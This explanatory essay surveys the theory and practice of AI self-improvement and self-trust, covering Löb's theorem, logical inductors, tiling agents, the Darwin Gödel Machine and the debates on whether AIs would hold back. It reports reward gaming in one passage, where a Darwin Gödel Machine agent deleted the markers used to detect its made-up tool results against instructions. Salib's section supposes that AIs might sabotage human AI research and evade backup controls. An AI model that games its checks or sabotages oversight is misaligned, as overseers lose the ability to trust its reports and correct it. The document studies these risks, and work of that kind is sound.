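Another option is to change what we mean by belief. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach 2024) starts from the fact that the proof of Löb's theorem works for belief as well as for provability. The theorem applies if the agent can form self-referential sentences, believes whatever the logic proves, believes ψ whenever it believes both φ and "φ implies ψ", and has positive introspection (whenever it believes φ, it believes that it believes φ). These conditions correspond, in order, to the diagonal lemma and the facts D1, D2 and D3 about PA.

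The usual logic of belief includes all of this except self-reference. It also has an axiom that the agent never believes a contradiction. The agent believes this axiom, so it believes "if I believe a contradiction, then the contradiction is true". If self-reference is added, it follows by Löb's theorem that the agent believes the contradiction. Ahrenbach calls this a "crash".

Ahrenbach's two replacement logics drop positive introspection, so an agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. Löb's theorem no longer follows, and the agent can believe that its own beliefs are consistent. In the first logic, the agent believes φ only if it doesn't believe that it fails to know φ, and in the second, only if it doesn't *know* that it fails to know φ.

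However, both logics keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that it knows everything the logic proves. Together they cause a different contradiction. Let S be the sentence "the agent does not know S". If the agent knew S, then S would be true and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know S. But that is S itself, so we have proved S, and by the rule the agent knows it, which is a contradiction. Richard Montague published an argument of this kind in 1963. Since Ahrenbach wants agents that can form such sentences, the axioms for knowledge need further changes.

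The axioms for belief avoid this argument because beliefs can be false. But they don't suit a machine whose beliefs are the theorems of PA, because D1 gives that machine positive introspection whether or not its designers want it. To use Ahrenbach's solution, the designers would need a different account of what the machine believes.

### A market in mathematical sentences

A logical inductor, the algorithm Garrabrant and colleagues described in 2016, learns to trust its later judgments. It treats its probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70 percent. Each day, a slow theorem prover outputs a few more theorems and the algorithm sets new prices.

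The traders in this market are all the strategies that a reasonably fast program can carry out. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below some fixed amount while its possible gains grow without limit. An algorithm is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

Suppose the price of a sentence kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60 cents forever. A trader could buy one share at each low and sell it at the next high, making at least 20 cents per round and never risking more than 40. A logical inductor can't allow this, so its price for every sentence must converge.

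To set prices that no trader can exploit, the algorithm combines the orders of an ever larger group of traders, each with a limited budget. On day n, it searches by brute force for prices at which the combined orders could earn at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whatever turns out to be true. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. The group's total gain can then never exceed $1.

A logical inductor's probabilities often become good long before a proof is found. For example, if no fast program can predict the distant digits of π, the inductor eventually assigns a probability near 10 percent to each claim of the form "the nth digit is a 7".

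The inductor can also come to trust a formal theory. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability on day n that PA has no proof of a contradiction in f(n) or fewer symbols approaches 1 as n grows. An inductor that receives only theorems of PA can learn the same about ZFC, a much stronger theory. But its probability that PA is consistent, with no limit on proof length, converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

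### What the self-trust theorem says

A logical inductor's price for a sentence today comes to equal the price it expects on a later day, but *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* points out that this does not mean it trusts the later price. An agent might give φ a probability of 50 percent and expect to become certain tomorrow, with equal chances of accepting or rejecting φ. Its expected price for tomorrow is then 50 cents, the same as today's, but the agent could still think that tomorrow's answer will be wrong.

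The self-trust theorem rules this out. Take a sequence of sentences φ₁, φ₂, … that a program can list efficiently, a threshold pₙ for each, and a later day f(n). Let Iₙ be 0 if the price of φₙ on day f(n) is at most pₙ, and 1 if it exceeds pₙ by more than a small margin. Within the margin, Iₙ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Count φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The theorem is:

*On day n, the inductor's expected value for φₙ × Iₙ is at least pₙ times its expected value for Iₙ, apart from a shortfall that shrinks to zero as n grows.*

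Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later give a sentence more than a 95 percent chance, it gives that sentence at least about a 95 percent chance now. It comes to think that a later version of itself will be confident for good reasons. If it didn't, a trader could buy the sentence cheaply today on condition that its price will be high later, and then sell at the higher price. (This reading needs some care. If the inductor thinks a high later price very unlikely, even a small shortfall can matter.)

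The margin is needed because sentences like "my price on day f(n) will be below 50 cents" would make the theorem false if the threshold were sharp. They cause the same trouble as G did for probabilistic reflection. With a gradual threshold, the inductor can trust its later judgment in general and still expect to do better on such sentences.

This is the general rule about later conclusions that probabilistic reflection didn't provide. It also makes self-trust depend on performance, which is close to Paul Christiano's view that such trust is an empirical matter. But the theorem holds only in the limit. The inductor's trust in its later self could still be badly misplaced on any finite number of days, and an agent that must decide today whether to build a successor can't tell if today is one of them.

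No improvement to the algorithm could remove this difficulty entirely. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a date after which the inductor's price must be above that threshold if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any given sentence is a theorem by searching simultaneously for a proof and for a date on which the price was too low for a theorem. One search would always succeed, because the price of a sentence with no proof settles below $1. No program can decide this for a theory like PA, so no program can calculate the dates.

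The theorem also covers only the same algorithm at a later time, not a successor with different code. And the inductor treats the published theorems as true, so if the prover works from a false but consistent theory, the inductor will eventually assign high probability to that theory's false theorems. The inductor can learn to trust its own later judgments without a soundness proof, but someone still has to choose a sound theory for the prover.

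### Assuming that later choices will be good

Researchers have recently studied when an agent that maximizes expected utility would not want to rewrite itself. The main result is in *Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues. They use updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent responds to each observation in the way it would have wanted to commit to before observing anything.

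In one version of the theory, an agent chooses its responses to all possible observations at once. If only its behavior affects its payoff, it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself, because it could have chosen the rewritten behavior in the first place. But it makes only one decision, so it never has to trust another version of itself.

A more realistic version chooses each response separately. Suppose the reservoir agent sees a forecast in the morning and may hear an alarm in the evening. In the morning, it can rewire itself so that it will open gate 3 if the alarm sounds. Demski and colleagues make five assumptions:

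- **Limited self-modification.** Each rewrite changes exactly one response to a different observation, and the new response isn't another rewrite.
- **Fine-grained fairness.** A rewrite is worth as much as pretending to make it, if the agent would give the new response anyway.
- **Faith in joint argmax.** The agent expects at least as much from "I will give whichever second response I calculate to be part of the best pair" as from the best pair itself.
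- **Action coordination.** The agent is certain that the second response that looks best by itself is also part of the best pair.
- **Knowledge of decision procedure.** The agent is certain that it takes whichever action it calculates to be best.

Their theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers a rewrite to its best ordinary action. The proof compares values in the agent's own estimation:

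1. Rewiring is worth the same as pretending to rewire in the morning and opening gate 3 in the evening. This is fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best pair of a morning action and an evening action, where the morning action isn't a rewrite.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best morning action together with whichever evening action the agent calculates to be part of the best pair. This is faith.
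4. That evening action is also the one that will look best by itself. This is coordination.
5. The agent already knows that it will do what looks best, so the value is just that of its best ordinary morning action.

The agent doesn't need to know which gate it will open in the evening, so the result satisfies the Vingean principle, at least formally. Löb's theorem doesn't apply, since nothing requires the agent to prove that its theorems are true. But line 3 plays the same role as the soundness schema did for the parent. It lets the agent go from "my later self will choose what it calculates to be best" to "that choice will be as good as the best", a step that is now assumed rather than proved.

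Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle. They also call their results mathematical sketches and describe the limits on self-modification as severe.

Under the theorem, the agent has no reason to change itself, but a self-improving system that could think faster or better often has a reason to. The assumption of faith excludes this case because it means the agent already expects its later choices to be as good as possible.

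A natural next step would be to combine the theorem with logical induction, so that the agent learns how good its choices are. But an updateless agent relies on the beliefs it had at the start, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues suggest extra conditions that might solve this problem, and conjecture that a better theorem would follow.

### What if the assumption is slightly wrong?

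A 2026 note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption of faith by allowing a shortfall of up to ε. Suppose the best pair of actions is worth 100, but the agent expects only 97 if it leaves the evening choice to its later self. Line 3 of the proof is then off by 3. The proof uses that line only once and the other lines still hold exactly, so rewiring can look better than the best ordinary action by at most 3.

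In general, an error of ε in the assumption gives an error of at most ε in the conclusion. The note derives similar terms for errors in coordination and in the agent's knowledge of its own procedure, and the total error is at most their sum. These bounds are useful because a theorem that failed completely when an assumption was slightly wrong would not apply to real machines.

The note then argues that an agent can learn to make these errors small. It uses Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer's model of bounded agents, in which an agent tests promises about rewards against what it receives. Under suitable conditions, the average error over all rounds approaches zero.

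An agent can still make large errors when its average error is low, though. Suppose it makes an error of 1, the largest possible, on rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and every later perfect square, and none on the others. After 10,000 rounds, it has made 100 such errors, and its average error is 0.01. The average keeps falling toward zero, but the large errors never stop. On any of those rounds, the agent could mistake a bad rewrite for a good one, and if it can change itself permanently, a single such mistake could be irreversible.

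The learning result depends on its own assumptions. One version assumes that the agent's response to one observation gives it no information about its response to the other, and that one morning action is best whatever happens in the evening. The note gives a weaker condition that the agent can check for itself, but an agent that relies on it may miss the best policy overall.

Another version drops these conditions and has the agent try every pair of actions infinitely often, though less and less frequently. The agent can do this without making irreversible rewrites, by trying the behavior a rewrite would have produced. But if the agent controls a reservoir, some of that behavior would flood the valley.

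All these versions assume that the agent uses the same learning system before and after the rewrite. The note leaves open what happens when the successor has a separate one, as it normally would if one machine built another.

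## What happens when successors are accepted on tests instead of proof?

Engineers usually test a new version of a program on some problems and keep it if it does well. They rarely prove that it is better than the old one. A machine that chooses its own successors this way never needs the soundness schema, because it never has to infer that a statement is true from a successor's proof of it. If the Löbian obstacle stopped capability growth in general, such a machine would stop improving too.

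### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that rewrites its own code, as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would, but tests each change instead of proving that it helps. They consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes. In their example, a coding agent gets a new tool for running tests, which might help or confuse it depending on how its language model was trained. It's hard to see how anyone could prove from axioms which it would do.

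The system starts with a single coding agent, a Python program through which a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) works on software. This agent has only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each of 80 rounds then produces a new agent:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favoring those with high scores and few working children.
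2. A second language model reads the log of a task that the parent failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change in its own code, which creates a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children then face another 140.
5. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

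The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python projects. The best agent solved 50.0 percent of them, up from 20.0 percent for the first agent. A second experiment used shorter exercises in several programming languages from the Polyglot benchmark. The score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 percent on the 50 exercises used in the search, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the whole benchmark. An agent chosen for its score on some exercises can be expected to score higher on those than on others, so the SWE-bench result may be somewhat inflated too.

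The agents gave themselves fairly ordinary improvements. They learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also began making several attempts at a task and using a language model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues compared the full system with three reduced versions:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 exercises) |
|---|---|---|
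| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The first agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row tests whether self-improvement helps by using a version in which the agents get better at programming but the agent that modifies them never improves. This version still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system. The 11-point difference suggests that better agents are also better at improving agents, though the full run cost about $22,000 and the reduced one about $10,000. The similar gap on Polyglot is probably not due to chance, since three runs of the full system averaged 40.7 percent with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

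The last row shows how much the system depends on its archive. Only about half of the new agents in the full SWE-bench run could still edit code. Without an archive, a working but badly damaged agent would become the parent of all later agents. The archive lets the system return to an earlier agent, or keep building on a poor one in case its descendants improve. In the line of agents that led to the best SWE-bench score, two scored lower than the agent before them. A rule that required proof of immediate improvement, or even just a higher test score, would have ended that line.

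Some of the improvements carried over to other language models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 percent. In similar tests with other models, the best Polyglot agent beat the first agent by only 1.2 or 1.3 points.

The system could not change its language model, the tests, or the procedure for choosing parents. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two less restricted systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive an agent's whole line of descendants is.

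### AI's part in building AI

Companies that develop language models now use them to develop the next ones. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its internal AI research and development work. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude examined how people and AI carried out this work, and a separate Claude model rated the AI's part on a scale from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully autonomous). "Led" means level 4, where the AI does most of a task from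 high-level instructions and humans only supervise. None of the work reached level 5. Because a Claude model rated Claude's part in the work, the estimate is probably best treated as rough.

METR, an outside evaluator, examined Anthropic from August to October. According to a summary by Globaia, METR thinks the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributes roughly 80 percent of the speedup to AI. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

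All of this growth happened without a proof that the next system would reason soundly. It isn't clear what such a proof would be about, since a language model doesn't reason in a fixed formal theory. These cases refute the claim that a system can't help build a more capable successor until it has proved the successor sound.

These results don't show how far self-improvement can go. People still supervise the work at Anthropic, and METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. The results also don't show that a system's goals would survive many rounds of change, because a programming benchmark doesn't measure that. The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a future in which AI improves itself without human help, and says it is "least certain about" whether anyone could then solve the alignment problem (making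 AI pursue the goals its designers intend).

### A candidate that is good only if rejected

Testing also has limits, which Moser and colleagues study using a gate. A gate is a program that examines a system's present version p and a candidate q, and always finishes by either accepting or rejecting q. They score a program 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 if it outputs anything else or runs forever. A candidate is an improvement if it scores higher than p.

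Their first theorem is that no gate can accept every improvement and reject everything else.

To prove it, suppose there is such a gate, and let p be a program that outputs 0 and so scores 0. Now write a candidate q that does the following when given the input 0:

1. It runs the gate on p and q.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

For step 1, q needs a copy of its own code, and a theorem by Stephen Kleene guarantees that we can write such a program. The gate always finishes, so q does too. If the gate accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so the gate was wrong to accept it. If the gate rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is better than p, so the gate was wrong to reject it.

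The argument extends from the simple score to any score that depends on what a program computes rather than how its code is written, provided that one possible program scores higher than another. In the reservoir example, q could run the gate on its own code, then behave like a good controller if the gate rejects q and like a bad one if the gate accepts q.

This is an undecidability result, like Alan Turing's theorem that no program can determine in general whether another program will ever finish. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that it is close to a restatement of Rice's 1953 theorem that no program can decide any nontrivial question about what other programs compute. The proof doesn't use Löb's theorem. The gate might not use axioms at all, and it doesn't have to prove that a theory is sound.

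Both results rely on self-reference, but stronger axioms affect them differently. An agent that can't approve a successor using PA can approve it once its designers give it the axioms of PA+1. New axioms don't help a gate in a comparable way, because the improved gate is another program with its own version of q.

Adding randomness doesn't help either. Suppose a gate flips coins and has at most a one-in-three chance of being wrong about any candidate. Another program could try every possible sequence of flips and choose the more likely verdict. That program would be a perfect gate that uses no randomness, which the theorem rules out. Hiding the gate's code makes q harder to find, but q still exists.

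A weaker requirement is that the gate pick some improvement from a list whenever the list contains one. Moser and colleagues show that this fails too. Let the first item on the list be a program that outputs 0 if the gate picks it and 1 if it doesn't, and let every other item be p. If the gate picks the first item, that item outputs 0 and is no better than p. If the gate doesn't pick it, the item outputs 1 and is an improvement the gate missed.

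### Gates that make mistakes in one direction

The theorem rules out a gate that never makes either kind of mistake. A gate can avoid accepting bad changes by rejecting everything. The Gödel machine uses a more useful gate, which accepts a candidate only with a proof that it is an improvement. If the proofs come from a sound theory, this gate never accepts a bad change either, but it misses infinitely many good ones. A program could list every pair of programs that the gate would accept by going through all possible proofs. No program can list exactly the true improvements, partly because that would require recognizing every p that runs forever. If the gate missed only finitely many improvements, adding them to the list of accepted pairs would give a complete list of true improvements, which is impossible.

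A gate that rejects infinitely many improvements can still let a system improve a great deal. If 1,000 useful changes are available and the gate rejects 990 of them, the system still gets the other ten. A rejected change may also have an acceptable equivalent. If the gate rejects q, q outputs 1, but the same gate could easily accept a one-line program that also outputs 1. Moser and colleagues state that their theorems "do not imply that self-improvement cannot occur".

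### What a time limit restores

A gate can be perfect by a more modest standard, where the score counts only what a program outputs within a fixed number of steps, T. The gate can then run each candidate for T steps and compare the results. If it also limits the number of candidates and the time spent producing each one, it always finishes. It picks only candidates whose measured score is higher than p's, and it always finds one if the candidates it checks include one.

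The self-referential candidate q no longer causes a contradiction. Before q can output anything, it has to run the gate, which runs q, which runs the gate again, and so on until the time is up. So q outputs nothing within T steps, and the gate rejects it, which is correct by the measured score. If q were allowed to continue, the copy of the gate inside it would eventually finish and reject q, and q would then output 1. So q is an improvement by the original score, and the gate is perfect only because the time limit changed what counts as an improvement.

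The Darwin Gödel Machine also tests agents on a finite set of tasks, with a time limit on every run. Its scores can therefore accurately measure what an agent does in the test and still leave out things the designers care about.

### A rising test score and a falling true score

Moser and colleagues show how much damage this gap can do over several updates. In their construction, adapted here to the reservoir, a program has to find safe gate settings for each of ten floods. It has an hour per flood in the test and a day in a real flood. The first version solves all ten but takes slightly more than an hour on each, so it fails the whole test. Each update makes the program fast enough to pass on one more flood but breaks its solution to another.

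| Version | Solved within an hour | Solved later that day | Never solved | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A gate that compares test scores accepts all five updates, and the program ends up solving half as many floods as it did at the start. The same construction works for any even number of tasks. The time limit that dealt with q doesn't prevent this, because none of the candidates examine the gate and nobody is trying to cheat.

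The example shows that such a decline is possible, but not how often it would happen. It also shows that proof can rule out a decline that testing can't. The programs are simple enough for PA to prove that each update lowers the true score, so a gate that required proof of a higher true score would have rejected all five updates.

Moser and colleagues suggest repeating the test from time to time with a longer limit. If the limit were a day for each flood, version 0 would score 10 and version 5 only 5, and the engineers could go back to an earlier version. But an even slower program could exceed the new limit too. How fast the true score can fall when candidates adapt to the testing schedule is an open question.

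In one experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a longer test wouldn't have helped, because an agent disabled the method used to detect failures. Zhang and colleagues wanted the system to stop its language model from making up the results of tools it had never run. The agent's code added special markers to the record whenever it really used a tool, so the scoring program counted any markers in the model's own text as evidence of a made-up result. One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 honestly. Another scored a perfect 2 after only two changes by deleting the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. The model could still make up results, but the scoring program could no longer detect them. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring program from the agents, and they saw this kind of cheating more often when they didn't hide it.

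## Could lack of trust lead an AI to hold back from improving itself?

A machine that accepts successors based on tests doesn't need proof that they are sound. But it might judge the tests too weak and keep its current version, in which case its lack of trust would limit its capability. How often this would happen depends on how sure a careful agent has to be before it changes itself. Benja Fallenstein and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, argued about this online in 2013.

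### A billion small changes

Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a copy of his own brain running on a computer and trying to become far more intelligent without losing its values. The copy considers billions of mostly small changes to itself and uses careful human reasoning to decide which are safe. Fallenstein expected the copy to break down or end up with very different values, unless it worked out how much confidence each change requires and realized that ordinary reasoning can't provide that much. It would then give up on making a billion changes, and only its own judgment would be stopping it from improving itself.

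The total risk depends heavily on the number of changes. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the copy's values, independently of the others. After ten changes, the chance of at least one failure is about 1 in 100,000. After a billion, we should expect about 1,000 failures, and the chance of none is about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero.

| Chance of failure per change | Chance of any failure in ten changes | Chance of any failure in a billion changes |
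|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.001% | Practically 100% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.00000001% | 1% |

The figure in the last row comes from Fallenstein's interview with Muehlhauser (2013) for MIRI, *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*. A risk below one in 100 billion per change would be enough for a 99 percent chance of getting through a billion changes.

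Testing can't establish such a low risk, because 95 percent confidence would require about 300 billion independent trials without a failure. Fallenstein's more basic objection was that an early change has to keep working as intended after the AI has become vastly more powerful, and nobody can test that in advance. In his announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, Yudkowsky similarly considers average scores on test problems unsuitable for judging changes to the code that interprets an AI's goals. Fallenstein concluded that only formally checked proofs could give enough confidence. The proofs would be about an ideal computer, and the AI would use error correction and probabilities to deal with the real one.

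Steinhardt's first choice would have been a statistical tool called a martingale. Suppose engineers could score how close a system is to losing its goal, from 0 (permanently safe) to 100 (goal lost). The system starts at 1, and each change moves the score up or down by 1 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 100. The chance that it ever reaches 100 is 1 percent, however many changes the system makes. The total risk can therefore stay small even though every change carries some risk.

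Fallenstein thought this mostly restated the problem, because it doesn't explain how to make the steps away from failure balance the steps toward it. The balance matters, because if 51 percent of the changes moved the score up, the chance of reaching 100 would be about 4 percent. Fallenstein told Muehlhauser that martingales sometimes permit slightly larger risks, but that most changes would still need extremely high confidence.

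Steinhardt also pointed out that an AI can choose changes that are easy to check. For example, it could sort every possible state of a reservoir into a few groups, such as low, high and overflowing, and list every move between groups that a new controller might cause. If no sequence of these moves leads to overflowing, the controller is safe. A program can check this without the soundness schema, because the check examines what the controller does, not what it has proved. Some safe changes would fail the check, but Steinhardt didn't think this would hold an AI back much.

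Fallenstein replied that such checks don't extend to a program that will write other programs, which will write others in turn. The first machine isn't capable of understanding the design of the millionth, so it has to rely on a general argument that each machine builds only safe machines. The Löbian obstacle arises in that argument.

Another participant suggested a smaller example. An AI bakes cakes with a robot arm, in a box that also contains a button that kills a puppy. A flawless safety module vetoes any action with a real chance of pressing the button. The designers then let the AI propose changes to its own code, which the module must also approve. The module could presumably approve a faster sorting routine that always gives the same results. But Fallenstein's side of the argument suggests that it would often veto changes that would make the AI a much better baker, because the designers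 built it to judge arm movements and it vetoes whatever it can't predict.

The two eventually agreed on where they differed. Steinhardt thought that because human reasoning doesn't seem to run into Löb's theorem, some similar kind of reasoning would probably be safe enough for a self-modifying AI. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely, and doubted that AI researchers would find such a method by accident.

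### Ten large changes

Paul Christiano argues in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* that an agent doesn't need a special theory of trust to make these decisions. He considers an agent that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. Such an agent can estimate how well things will go if a particular successor exists, just as it estimates anything else. If the agent is well calibrated, so that things it considers 90 percent likely happen about 90 percent of the time, it won't systematically overrate or underrate the successor.

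Suppose a successor would gain 30 points by running the reservoir slightly better, but would cause a flood and lose 3 million points if its goal had changed. The agent should accept the successor if the chance of a changed goal is below about 1 in 100,000, and otherwise keep the present version. So it might well hold back, but only when that better serves its own goal.

An agent can't easily check whether it is calibrated about very unlikely events. A few hundred outcomes are enough to check its 90 percent forecasts, but not a forecast of 1 in 100,000, especially if the first failure would be a disaster. Christiano's agent does no worse than people would at such estimates, but people may be bad at them too.

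Christiano replies that the arithmetic assumes too many changes. Ten improvements of 30 percent each multiply a system's efficiency by 1.3¹⁰, or almost 14. He thinks we should talk about tens of changes, not billions, because once AI does most of the work of designing AI, a few such steps make the original designers' efforts obsolete. At 30 percent each, a millionfold gain takes only 53 changes. With a one-in-a-million risk per change, the total risk would be about 1 in 19,000.

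The gains might come in much smaller pieces, but a system can save them up and install them together. If it waits until they add up to 30 percent, it runs at most 23 percent slower than it could have, since 1/1.3 is about 0.77.

A package of many small changes still has many places where something could go wrong. Christiano answers that related changes tend to fail together. Suppose harmful changes can get through only if a system's testing method has a certain flaw, and there is a 1 percent chance that it does. Then the total risk from a thousand changes is at most 1 percent. If each change had an independent 1 percent risk, at least one failure would be almost certain. This seems right about the total risk, but the tests won't reveal a flaw that they all share.

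Christiano worries mainly about errors that conceal themselves, because a system with a changed goal might hide the change. He thinks such errors are much easier to avoid than errors in general, because a mistake would have to leave the program behaving almost exactly as intended while subtly changing its goal. Earlier versions could also watch their successors work. If a successor is only slightly more capable, the earlier version can listen to its arguments and judge the results. This reply is weakest for large jumps in capability, but a system that makes large jumps also needs fewer changes.

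Christiano gives more space to the worry that caution might be a disadvantage. If safety requires very high confidence, a careful AI might correctly refuse every risky change while competitors race ahead and let their systems' goals drift. The careful party would then have a safe system but little influence. He answers that people can delegate the problem to AI. An AI with human-level reasoning is as good as people at judging whether a system is reliable, so it can do this work when the need arises. He sees little benefit in doing it decades earlier, unless the problem turns out to be exceptionally hard.

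One objection to delegation is that an AI may inherit a mistake about how to reason. If its designers leave out a valid form of reasoning, the AI may regard that form as an error and build successors that reject it too. Christiano expects an AI that wants accurate predictions to adopt whatever reasoning produces them. That may work for reasoning about things the AI can observe, but it can't learn from how its successors turn out in the far future until after it has made the decision.

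### When a successor might have other goals

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues that an AI capable of improving itself would usually have good reason not to. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, starts from the familiar argument that an AI more capable than people could endanger them if it had different goals. An improved AI could endanger the original AI for the same reason. (Salib says that words like "fear" can be taken as metaphors for how such a system would act.)

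An AI may find it hard to give a successor its own goals, because AI systems learn their goals in training, and these may differ from what the designers rewarded. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI received rewards for opening chests, each of which took one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest.

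A successor trained with the same rewards might learn yet another goal. In Salib's example, an AI rewarded for making paper clips comes to value bending metal into the right shape. Its successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it is a failure by the first AI's standards. The first AI can't copy its own goal into the successor, because the goal is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib concludes that aligning a more capable system is about as hard for an AI as it is for people.

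Whether an AI would hold back therefore depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals.

| Order of arrival | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| Improve, recognize, align | Improves itself until it recognizes the risk, then waits until it can align successors |
| Improve, align, recognize | Improves itself without a pause |
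| Recognize, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors |
| Recognize, align, improve | Starts as soon as it can improve itself, since it can already align successors |
| Align first, then the others in either order | Starts as soon as it can improve itself |

Salib considers the third row by far the most likely, because he thinks easier abilities will usually arrive first. Most people can understand why a powerful AI with different goals would be dangerous, few can build an AI better than the best existing one, and nobody has solved alignment. He also argues that each ability includes most of what the easier ones require. For instance, an AI that can improve itself on purpose must already understand that it has goals and that a better version might pursue them in unexpected ways.

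He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". This would give people a chance to solve alignment before the AIs do.

Each AI in a group might still improve itself for fear that the others would. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than people can. There might be only a few of them at first, and they might be able to show each other their code, as the two copies of FairBot did in the Prisoner's Dilemma. He also suggests that they might sabotage people's AI research by corrupting data or adding bugs, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones.

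### Improvements that create no rival

Readers of a shorter version of Salib's paper objected that many improvements don't involve building another agent. An AI could get faster processors, learn more about the world, add a search engine or train narrow programs for particular jobs. Some readers expected improvements like these to take an AI well beyond human level before it had to risk its goals.

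Salib agreed that some changes are less risky, but thought they were also less likely to transform what an AI can do. He added that even a large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. A human mind that ran thousands of times faster would find the physical world almost motionless, and might lose interest in much of it. This seems possible for a huge speedup, but it gives an AI little reason to refuse a processor twice as fast.

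An AI could also run more copies of itself. Salib worries that if its goal were something like "maximize the metal that I bend", it would be creating competitors, because each copy would want to do the bending itself. A reader suggested that the AI could delete each copy once that copy finished its task, and forbid copies of copies. That wouldn't remove all the risk, but an AI under pressure might accept the remainder.

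Other readers asked why an AI couldn't change itself in small steps and return to a backup if its goals began to shift. Salib replied that a version with new goals wouldn't want to go back. He is right if that version controls the backup. If the old version or a separate program controls it, the new version's wishes may not matter unless it is clever enough to get around that control.

Competition may be a stronger reason to take the risk. If an AI expects its developers to replace it next month with a model that doesn't share its goals, staying as it is would be no safer than changing. One reader said they would create a far more powerful successor with only roughly similar values if the alternative were losing everything they cared about. Similarly, suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a rival's faulty system will take over the reservoir gates and cause the same flood unless the reservoir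 agent improves. If improving removes that danger, the agent should accept a risk of up to about 10 percent from its own successor.

Another reader pointed out that the caution Salib describes might restrain the wrong systems. An AI with a simple goal, such as making paper clips, could find it easier to check that a successor shares its goal than an AI with something like human values, more of which could be lost in copying. The AI with the simple goal would then be less cautious about improving itself. Someone else doubted that simplicity helps much, because the hard part may be giving a system any chosen goal at all.

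### Has progress leveled off?

AI progress doesn't appear to have plateaued. Salib wrote in 2024 that GPT-4 didn't yet seem very good at machine learning research. By 2026, Claude was doing a large share of Anthropic's AI research and development, and METR thought AI had probably sped up the company's progress.

This evidence counts against a general slowdown so far, but it only weakly tests Salib's argument about what AIs would choose, because people still supervise the work. Salib acknowledged that people might push AI past human level themselves.

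The evidence does cast doubt on one step in his reasoning, because recognizing the risk doesn't seem to be enough to make an AI pause. Language models could already explain the danger of misaligned successors when he wrote, and later models still helped build their successors. Perhaps these models don't have stable goals that a successor could threaten, or perhaps training has made them do the work that people ask for.

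### Which doubts come from Löb's theorem?

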